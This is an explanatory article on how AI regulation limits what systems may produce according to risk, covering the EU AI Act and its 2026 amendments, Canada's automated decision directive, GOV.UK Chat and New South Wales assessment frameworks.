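# Limits on what AI systems may say or produce, set by the risk of the use

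## What it means to limit an AI output by risk

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence sorts AI systems, or their uses, into levels of risk and attaches heavier legal consequences to the higher levels. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Risk here usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Regulators had already used the approach for decades in fields such as food safety and banking. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its appeal to a shortage of time and money, because it let officials concentrate on the worst dangers and leave most of an industry alone. Fry finds no settled definition of "risk-based", but the various schemes all rank risks to help officials choose what to ban, what to watch closely and what to ignore.

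A ranking like this could also govern what a system produces. As the stakes rise, a law might let a chatbot explain but not advise, or advise but not decide. Existing regimes mostly do not work this way. The general ones respond to risky uses with process duties, which govern how an organisation builds, assesses or supervises a system but do not change what it may produce. An output limit is a rule or technical measure that forbids, narrows or sets conditions on what the system may produce. Such limits exist, but they are narrower and are scattered across court rules, rules on professional advice, government directives and the policies of AI companies.

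### The scale from information to action

An output is anything an AI system produces, such as a text, an image or a decision. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide outputs broadly into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A slightly different scale is more useful for thinking about limits. It runs from information to recommendation, decision and then action, and each step leaves less for a person to do before the output takes effect. A chatbot for government benefits could produce outputs at all four points on this scale.

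| Output type | What the benefits chatbot produces | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An explanation of the rules | Applies the rules to the case |
| Recommendation | A statement that this person probably qualifies | Decides whether to claim, or whether to grant the claim |
| Decision | A grant or refusal of the claim | Carries out the decision, or contests it |
| Action | A stop on a payment | Notices the stop and tries to reverse it |

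An output's place on the scale depends partly on how it is used. The European Commission points out that a recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically. If an office pays every claimant whom the chatbot rates as "probably qualifies", the chatbot is deciding claims. The Commission's category of decisions also includes the last row of the table, since it covers any fully automated process that produces an outcome without human intervention. That row is still worth separating from other decisions because a stopped payment can leave someone short of rent before any official has looked at the reasons.

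The line between information and recommendation is probably the hardest one to enforce, as GOV.UK Chat shows. The UK government launched this chatbot in its mobile app on May 14, 2026. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's public record of the trial version from October 2025, the tool answers from published government guidance and does not make decisions or take actions for users. A second language model checks each draft answer for advice, among other things, before the user sees it. Yet the government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), includes "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among the questions the tool should handle. That question combines a request for information with a request to assess one person's case. The chatbot can reply with the conditions for the benefit and a link to an eligibility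 checker, but a pensioner who meets every condition will take the reply to mean that they qualify.

A system low on the scale can still do serious harm. *When is a decision automated*, a taxonomy of automated systems for fundamental-rights analysis, gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021. The algorithm supplied a risk assessment but did not make the decisions, and the government later called it "institutionally racist". The scale measures how much stands between an output and its effect. How bad the effect is also depends on other things, including what officials do with a score.

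### What a risk tier can do

A risk tier is a level, such as low or high, that a regime assigns to a use or a system. The level determines the consequences, which can be a ban, a set of process duties or an output limit.

A ban removes the use altogether. The European Commission explains in the employment section of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that a prohibited system is unlawful whatever safeguards its makers or users add, while a high-risk system only faces heavier compliance obligations. The AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, for instance, so a benefits agency that scored claimants in a prohibited way could not make the scheme lawful by having an official review the scores. Some bans come very close to output limits because the forbidden practice is generating a certain kind of content. A July 2026 amendment to the Act, summarised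 in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added prohibitions concerning non-consensual sexual deepfakes. These apply from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

A high risk tier usually brings process duties. *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, lists the main ones for high-risk systems in the EU: risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. An agency could meet all of these duties for its benefits chatbot and still let it refuse claims, though the duties may well make those refusals more accurate.

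Canada provides the clearest general example of a risk tier that restricts what a system may do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. The 2023 text sorts systems into four levels by the impact of the decision, from brief and reversible effects at level I to irreversible and perpetual ones at level IV. Systems at levels I and II may issue decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A chatbot might decide claims by itself if the payments were small and errors easily corrected, but the same software could at most recommend an outcome if a wrong refusal would do lasting damage. The wording proposed in November 2024, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the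 Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this rule and added that humans review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The government then amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The Canadian rule is more than a duty of human oversight, because it removes the final decision from the system's permitted outputs. A duty to supervise would let the system issue the decision while someone watched. The limit is still modest, since the system may recommend a refusal and an official may accept the recommendation every time.

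Not every output limit depends on risk. The filter in GOV.UK Chat screens each answer for advice, whether the user could lose a few pounds or a pension. A limit set by risk, by contrast, gets stricter as the stakes rise. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is an intermediate case because it depends on the stakes but has a single threshold rather than graded tiers. *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Law & More, explains that the article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

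### When the output type sets the tier

The type of output can also help determine which risk tier a system belongs to. The European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples from public benefits. Under these guidelines, a chatbot that gives an official existing facts about an applicant, such as the applicant's age, is not high-risk, provided the official must review the information. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about whether the applicant is eligible is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the final decision. Systems that recommend granting unemployment benefit or generate the eligibility decision itself are also high-risk. A tool that only flags applications for a fraud check is high-risk too, because a flag can expose the applicant to delay, suspension or refusal.

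In these examples, the risk tier determines which process duties apply to a benefits chatbot, but it doesn't limit what the chatbot may do. Suppose an agency starts with the chatbot that only looks up facts, and later adds answers about individual eligibility. The new output moves the chatbot into the high-risk tier, which triggers the process duties (for listed uses like this one, the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027). Once the agency meets those duties, it can also let the chatbot decide claims. The chatbot is already high-risk, so its tier doesn't change, and nothing in the tier forbids the new output. Other law might, particularly Article 22 of the GDPR.

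The tiers may still influence what agencies build. Some agencies will probably limit their chatbots to plain facts to avoid the paperwork, but an agency willing to do the paperwork doesn't have to.

Canada combines both relations in one scheme. A department fills in a questionnaire of 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes. The type of decision is one of the factors in the score. The score sets the impact level, which determines whether the system may issue a final decision. Output type also matters before scoring begins. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs clients to government websites. Canada's threshold for coverage is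 lower than the European one. The directive covers a tool that summarises client information for an officer determining eligibility, though perhaps only at level I, while the Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for much the same purpose.

### Use, person and model

Regimes also differ in what they classify by risk. The EU's high-risk category depends mainly on use, so the same language model can be unregulated when it suggests recipes and high-risk when it assesses benefit claims.

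A tier can also depend partly on who is served. Canada's proposed 2024 wording includes the "identity factors of the clients that may be impacted" among the reasons for a higher or lower tier. Two offices running identical chatbots could be placed in different tiers because one serves people who are more exposed to harm.

Tiers based on model capability ignore both how a model is used and who uses it. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, link "systemic risk" to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a designation applies to the model in every product built on it, so a regulator cannot use it to determine whether one of those products is advising pensioners.

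### Who is responsible, and for which use

The AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a benefits agency built a chatbot on a company's model and launched it under the agency's name, the agency would be both provider and deployer of the chatbot, and the company would be the provider of the underlying model. A claimant who uses the chatbot at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

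The intended purpose of a system is the use for which the provider means it, as described in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system's classification under the EU scheme depends on its intended purpose. This approach suits a benefits chatbot well, but it is much less suited to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which people can use for almost any task. The same person may ask the assistant for a recipe and, a minute later, whether to appeal against the loss of a disability payment.

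Lawmakers, courts and companies have taken five main approaches to these problems. The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used and imposes duties on risky uses. Australian state governments grade their AI projects by risk and send the riskier ones for review. Some courts and public bodies forbid particular outputs. Rules on medical, therapy and financial services restrict certain kinds of advice. AI companies build limits into their own products, and these limits can vary with the request, the user and the model.

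These approaches differ on three points. The first is who determines a system's intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) holds that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses has in effect intended those uses too. The second is whether human review is enough. Canada relies on a human decision-maker at its higher levels, while the law firm Arthur Cox interprets EU rules to mean that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The third is what people lose when a system withholds advice they asked for. For example, Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an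 estate and got the reply "I cannot give advice".

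## The EU AI Act mainly regulates uses

The EU AI Act imposes procedural duties on most risky uses, but it limits outputs in a few places. Some of its bans forbid a particular kind of inference or image, and a few other provisions restrict what people may do with a facial recognition match.

| Tier | What it covers | Main consequence | Effect on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Ten practices, including certain kinds of social scoring | A ban | Some of the bans forbid a specific output |
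| High-risk systems (Article 6) | Listed uses such as recruitment, and some regulated products | Process duties | No general limit, but conditions on acting on biometric matches |
| Transparency cases (Article 50) | Chatbots, synthetic media and emotion recognition, among others | Notices and marks | The content can stay the same but needs a mark or notice |
| All other systems | Most everyday software, such as spam filters | Support for the AI literacy of staff | None |

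A system can belong to more than one tier. A chatbot that decides benefit claims is high-risk, and its provider must also ensure that claimants know they are dealing with AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models and reduce the risks they find. A company may well do this by training its model to refuse certain requests, but the Act largely leaves the choice of measure to the company.

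### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, policing and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift. Much of the published guidance on the Act still gives the old dates.

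A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that launched a claims chatbot in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three years before having to comply.

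The postponement does not affect the bans. Eight have applied since February 2, 2025, and the two new ones since December 2, 2026. Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, with a short grace period for one of its duties.

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment because they refer to different steps. The Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position of June 16 and the Council's decision of June 29. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the presidents of the two institutions signed the text on July 8. The Official Journal uses the date of signature, so the regulation's official date is July 8, 2026. The regulation appeared in the Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27.

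### The duties on high-risk systems

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider has to make sure the system meets them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments left most of these requirements unchanged. Suppose the benefits agency is the provider of its chatbot and wants it to refuse claims by itself.

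Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The agency must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the chatbot against measures and thresholds set in advance. If it found that the chatbot wrongly refuses people with irregular earnings, it could improve the data, send those cases to an official, or stop the chatbot from refusing anyone. The last two remedies would narrow the chatbot's outputs, but Article 9 prescribes neither. It requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". If nothing else reduced the risk enough, dropping the output might be the only way to comply, so Article 9 comes closer to an output limit than the other requirements do. However, the provider makes the first judgment of what is acceptable.

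Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the agency must check them for biases. Article 11 requires technical documentation before launch, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions that tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. These requirements could make the chatbot's refusals better founded and easier to check, but the chatbot could still issue them.

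Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The type of output matters only because the article requires extra awareness of this bias when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The chatbot could still refuse a claim before any official had read it, as long as staff could monitor the system and reverse its decisions.

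Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold below which a system may not be used to make decisions. The provider must declare the chatbot's accuracy in the instructions, and a low figure would presumably deter buyers.

Deployers have their own duties, set out in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, check the input data they control, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing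 from the EU database. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

The duty to follow instructions can indirectly limit what a system may produce. If a company sells a chatbot with instructions that confine it to recommendations, an agency violates Article 26 by letting it decide claims. But the company chose that limit and could loosen it in the next version, and an agency that builds its own chatbot writes its own instructions.

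### Acting on a biometric match

The high-risk rules are stricter for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing faces or other physical features with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

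This condition applies to the use of an output. The system may still produce the match, and the paragraph does not limit how many matches it produces or whom it matches. The condition is stricter than ordinary oversight, under which a person must be able to overrule the system but need not confirm each result.

Article 14(5)'s requirement that two people check a match has a wide exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply there if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The requirement also covers only "remote" identification. The European Commission gives the example of a stadium whose cameras check people at the gate against a list of banned visitors. This identification is not remote because visitors have to step in front of the camera, so a fan wrongly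 turned away would have no right to a check by two people.

When police search recorded material for a suspect's face, Article 26(10) also bars them from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. Article 5(3) has the same rule for live identification in public places. As under the Canadian rule for high-impact decisions, the system may inform the decision but not settle it. These provisions are also modest in the same way, since an officer who adds one weak piece of evidence to a match is no longer relying solely on the match.

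Only the rule on live identification applies today. The two-person check and the rule on recorded material belong to the postponed high-risk provisions, so they start in December 2027.

### Emotion inference in different settings

The bans in Article 5 differ in how directly they target an output. One restricts how people gather data, by forbidding them to build facial recognition databases through indiscriminate scraping. The ban on manipulation depends on the technique and the harm it causes or is likely to cause. Other bans forbid anyone to market or use systems that make certain inferences, such as predicting a person's likelihood of committing a crime from profiling or personality traits alone, or deducing individuals' race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.

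The Act treats the same inference about a person's emotions differently depending on the setting. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. If software listens to a voice and reports that the speaker is anxious, an employer may not use it to monitor staff, and a university may not use it on students in an oral exam. But an employer might invoke the exception for a system meant to detect panic in people operating dangerous machinery.

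The ban does not apply outside work and education. A market research firm may play adverts to volunteers at home and use the same software to report how they feel. Emotion recognition is on the Annex III list, so the firm's system is normally high-risk and will have to meet the process duties from December 2027. Article 50 also requires the firm to tell the volunteers that the system is operating, and that duty already applies. Systems under the medical or safety exception are subject to the same rules, because the exception lifts only the ban.

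The high-risk duties do not restrict what the firm's software may infer. It could label a volunteer "ashamed" or "attracted to the presenter" instead of "anxious" and remain in the same risk tier, although data protection law might prevent this. Until December 2027, the notice is the Act's main protection for the volunteers.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, justify the stricter rule by the imbalance of power at work and in education. A worker, unlike a volunteer, usually cannot refuse to be analysed. So the ban is an output limit that depends on the stakes of the use. If the Act applied this idea more widely, its risk-based limits on output would take the same form.

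The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions may cover only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes this restriction. The wording of the ban does not, but the recitals suggest that the restriction applies there too. On that reading, an employer could still use software that infers anger from the words of an email, even though the worker might find this just as intrusive.

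### Sexual images and general image tools

The two newest bans regulate generated content most directly. A scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, prompted them. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls after Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. A ban confined to specialised "nudification" apps would not have covered Grok, because it is a general assistant.

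Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, except where national law recognises a right to produce the material, such as for a criminal investigation or a test of the system's own safeguards.

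Read alone, these two points would catch almost any capable image generator. A further paragraph, Article 5(1a), narrows them. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations. In the first, producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. The second covers general tools, and it has several elements that must all be present:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable.
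- Users can reproduce the output, and can do so without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The bans therefore reach general image tools that lack preventive measures. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it intended the tool for a harmless use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not place such systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards.

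The law leaves the choice of safeguards open. The European Union lists several options in the recitals of the amending regulation, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting usage and detecting abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. So a single image that gets past the safeguards does not prove a violation, but a provider's failure to block a known trick that works every time probably does.

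Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, worried that a ban might go too far. It argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when a third party misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final wording addresses much of this concern. It excludes outputs that require significant technical modification, and the recitals take into account how a provider releases its system, including as open source. Open-source models are still not fully exempt, because the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 5.

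A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of creating the forbidden material. A design studio does not break the ban if it makes lawful posters with a poorly protected tool, or if its tool produces a forbidden image by accident. Since private users are not deployers, a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home seems to fall outside this ban, although the recitals note that the same conduct may be a crime under other law.

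Violations of the new bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the afternoon of December 2, the first day of the bans. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of such tools. One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites exist to produce the banned material, so the law clearly covers them and the difficulty is enforcement.

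These bans directly limit what AI systems may produce, and they require companies to build technical limits into general products. They do not get stricter as the risk of the use rises. The same image is banned whether someone wants it for blackmail or a private joke, because lawmakers judged the content harmful enough to ban in every setting where the person shown has not consented.

### How a narrower output can lower the tier

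Article 6(3) connects outputs and risk in the opposite direction. It lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk tier by keeping what the system does narrow. A system in an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
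- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

In recruitment, a system that merely supports a recruiter's decision can be high-risk, but a tool that organises the information in CVs to make searching easier can qualify for the exemption, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. A company selling the second tool avoids most of the duties described above because the tool only organises information and leaves the recommendation to the recruiter.

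The exemption never applies to a system in an Annex III use that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that puts each applicant's qualifications into a table probably does not profile anyone. If it also scores applicants for reliability, it profiles them and stays high-risk even if recruiters give the score little weight.

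The European Commission's draft guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the exemption's four conditions, Cuatrecasas reports. Under the draft, the exemption also does not apply if the system is part of a larger one, including a system of AI agents, whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A company therefore could not split a hiring tool into modules that read CVs, compare them and draft the shortlist, and then call each module preparatory.

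Providers first assess their own systems. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system. National authorities may ask for the documents. The 2026 amendment kept this registration but shortened it.

Language models make the assessment less stable. A recruiter can ask a chatbot that summarises CVs which applicant looks best, and the chatbot will probably answer unless something prevents it. The conditions refer to what the provider intends the system to do, so one such answer may not change its classification. But a provider would struggle to defend the exemption for a product that ranked applicants whenever someone asked. A cautious provider would therefore block such answers. Article 6(3) would then lead to an output limit, but a voluntary one, which the provider could remove at any time by accepting the high-risk duties.

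### Labelling under Article 50

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Deployers must also give the notice about emotion recognition.

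The grace period gave systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply with the requirement for machine-readable marking. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for missing marks as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for violating the bans. The Commission did not publish draft guidelines on Article 50, which it prepared alongside a code of practice on marking and labelling, until May 8, 2026, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

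The marking duty is a condition on outputs because a provider may not offer an image generator whose pictures are unmarked. The condition is very light, since it need not change the picture itself. It also applies in broadly the same way to a picture of a birthday cake as to a fake picture of a queue outside a failing bank. The duty to disclose deepfakes follows risk a little more closely because it depends on whether the content would mislead someone.

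A company could label a deepfake correctly and still violate Article 5 if the deepfake manipulated people into seriously harmful decisions. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the labelling duties are additional to the ban on deceptive techniques, which is much narrower in scope.

### The case for regulating uses

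The Act has good reason to regulate mainly uses, because a language model can produce an almost unlimited variety of text and no legislature could list all the dangerous outputs in advance. Even the ban on intimate images, one of the easiest kinds of content to define, needed detailed clarification. The European Union had to specify in the recitals that the ban leaves out cartoonish bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, consensual try-on apps and certain medical images. A separate paragraph of Article 5 protects edits that do not increase exposure, such as a change of background. A similar list for bad financial or legal advice would be much longer and would still have gaps.

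The harm a sentence can do also depends on where it appears. "You do not qualify for this benefit" is harmless in a training exercise for new officials, but in a letter from the benefits agency it can deprive someone of income. "The speaker sounds anxious" may help a doctor but unfairly damage an employee. A rule about uses can treat such cases differently, which a rule based only on the words could not do.

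Lawmakers acknowledge in the recitals that the new bans interfere with the rights to freedom of expression and information, but defend the bans as "closely tailored". The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows for consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards for general tools. A general ban on AI advice about debt or divorce would be much harder to defend as closely tailored, since most such advice is lawful and some of it is useful.

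These arguments are strong against lists of forbidden content that apply everywhere, but much weaker against a limit on the type of output in a named use. Canada reserved high-impact final decisions for humans without having to list forbidden sentences. The Act itself contains rules of this kind, in its ban on inferring emotions at work and its condition on police use of biometric matches. EU lawmakers could have added that no system may issue the final refusal of a benefit. Such a rule would be short, depend on the use, and hardly affect freedom of expression. The case for regulating uses therefore does not explain why the Act has so few output limits within its high-risk uses.

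### What fixed categories miss

The main objection to the Act's approach is that dangerous advice often falls outside the listed uses. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits if public authorities, or others acting for them, use the systems. A claimant at home may ask a private company's chatbot whether to appeal against the loss of a disability payment. If the chatbot wrongly advises against it and the deadline passes, the claimant may lose as much money as they would through a wrong decision by the agency. Yet the agency's system is high-risk, and the category does not cover the company's chatbot when it advises a claimant. (The classification of general-purpose assistants raises further difficulties of its own.)

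The Act leaves a similar gap for health advice, such as when someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking an antidepressant. Rules on medical devices can cover software made to give such advice, but the question does not correspond to any use listed in Annex III. The ban on manipulation is also unlikely to help, because it covers only subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour, and a chatbot can give bad advice without using any of them.

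Article 7 allows the Commission to add new uses to the list in Annex III only if they pose at least as much risk as the existing ones and belong to one of the areas already covered. The criteria for judging that risk include how far people depend on the outcome, how vulnerable they are, whether a human can override the system and whether the harm is reversible. These criteria would suit many kinds of advice quite well. A chatbot for people in a mental health crisis could rate as risky on nearly all of them, but if it falls outside the existing areas, adding it would take new legislation.

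Defenders of the Act can reply that it was meant to work alongside other laws. It leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, and rules for particular professions may cover advice that Annex III does not. A fixed list also lets a company find out before launch whether the heavy duties apply, which would be difficult if the answer depended on every conversation. This defence is reasonable, but it makes protection for the claimant with the disability payment depend on whether one of those other laws applies. The AI Act itself entitles the claimant to little more than a notice that the adviser is a machine and an invisible mark in its text.

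## Australian state governments grade projects and review the risky ones

Several Australian state governments grade their agencies' AI projects by risk and send the riskier ones to a panel for review. These frameworks bind only public agencies. They cover a chatbot launched by a state agency, but not a private company's assistant, even when someone asks it whether to appeal against the loss of a disability payment. They apply widely within government. In New South Wales (NSW), agencies that deploy systems with AI components must complete an assessment, according to Digital NSW's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The EU AI Act, by contrast, leaves most everyday software almost untouched.

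The state frameworks also address a system's outputs more closely. A system that acts by itself usually gets a higher rating than one that informs an official. But the rating mostly determines how much scrutiny a project gets, and the agency nearly always makes the final decision about the system's outputs.

### The 2022 scale in New South Wales

From 2022, NSW agencies assessed their projects with the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework*, which had a scale of five risk levels.

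| Risk level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Gives people insights from non-sensitive data, for analysis and not for daily operations | Reports on historical data |
| Low | Gives staff insights or alerts, or acts without routine oversight, where little harm is possible | Alarm system, automated door |
| Midrange | Gives people insights, decisions or recommendations to act on, with some potential for harm, or analyses sensitive data | Public-facing chatbot, red light camera |
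| High | Makes and carries out decisions itself, either to keep people safe or within a set range, with exceptions going to a person | Anti-lock brakes, loan application system |
| Very high | Makes and carries out decisions itself that can harm people's wellbeing | Autonomous reviews of benefit eligibility, self-driving car |

A project's grade depended heavily on whether the system was "operational", meaning that it acted in the world or prompted a person to act. In a state housing department, for example, a report on last year's waiting times would have been very low risk, or midrange if it drew on data about vulnerable tenants. A tool that recommended which applicant should get the next flat, for an official to act on, would have been at least midrange. If the tool allocated the flats itself and could wrongly leave a family without one, it would have been very high risk. The levels roughly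 followed the scale from information through recommendation to decision and action.

The risk level depended on more than the type of output. An automated door acts without human oversight, but it was rated low risk because it can do little harm. Recommendations on prison sentences were an example of very high risk, even though a judge would still pass the sentence. That example doesn't fit the level's description, which refers to systems that carry out decisions autonomously. The government presumably considered even a recommendation dangerous when someone's liberty depended on it.

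At the end of the assessment, the responsible officers decided whether the project should continue unchanged, continue with more safeguards, or stop. The risk level did not determine what a system could produce. An operational system with high or very high risks needed project-specific legal advice and a pilot followed by a formal review. If the system could cause significant or irreversible harm, the default was to stop, but clear legal advice could allow the project to continue, with ethics approval to follow. The framework's example of an irreversible harm was wrongly denying someone a pension with no way to overturn the decision. Agencies also had to pause any project that gave people no easy and cheap way to appeal.

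These were serious obstacles for a system that refused pensions by itself, but an agency that overcame them could still launch it. Unlike Canada's directive, the scale did not limit high-risk systems to making recommendations.

One sentence in the 2022 document reads like an output limit. It cited the state's AI Ethics Policy for a commitment that AI would not make "unilateral decisions that impact our citizens or their human rights". Read literally, this would have banned autonomous reviews of benefit eligibility, but the document placed those reviews on its scale and set out how a very high-risk project could go ahead. The assessment had no step that enforced the commitment, so the commitment seems to have been a principle for agencies to bear in mind.

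An outside body had to review the self-assessment if a project cost more than $5 million, drew on a particular state fund, or still had midrange or higher risks after the agency's countermeasures. The body's recommendations were not binding, but an agency that rejected one had to record its reasons.

Non-binding review can still change projects. *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* (Brookes) reports that the state's AI Review Committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year, all of them only after changes. One project was a facial matching system that sped up background checks on people who work with children. The committee had more influence than might be expected of an advisory body, although the changes may have concerned data or security rather than what the systems produced.

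### Sixteen questions and an automatic score

Daniel Ward, an adviser in the state's Office for AI, told Digital NSW that the 2022 assessment took more than 40 hours and needed so much expert input that it deterred low-risk projects. It also depended heavily on agencies' own judgment, since they rated their own risk. Its replacement, the AI Assessment Framework, arrived in January 2026, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government establishes committee to oversee agency AI use*.

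Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* describes a workbook, currently an Excel file, that takes an agency through these steps:

1. The agency records what the AI is for and who is responsible for it, and confirms that people with the right expertise are taking part.
2. It answers 16 questions, on matters such as the system's autonomy, its data and the kinds of decisions it influences or makes.
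3. The workbook calculates a risk level and lists the assurance activities that the agency must complete, such as a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cybersecurity review.
4. The agency can work through further questions that identify more risks and point to good-practice controls.
5. The agency records its sign-off, enters any high or critical use in its AI register and refers that use to the AI Review Committee.

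The agency must repeat the assessment whenever the system's features, data, purpose or decision context change. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* notes that the duty covers every use of AI, including uses outside formal projects.

Official descriptions of the levels differ. Ward lists low, medium and high, while the page on the workbook also refers to critical uses. The difference has little effect on referral, because both high and critical uses go to the committee.

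The more important change is that the workbook now calculates a use's risk level before mitigations are taken into account. Under an earlier version of the framework, described by Australian Government Architecture, agencies considered escalating a project if its risk remained high after they had applied all their controls. An agency confident in its safeguards could therefore keep a project away from the committee.

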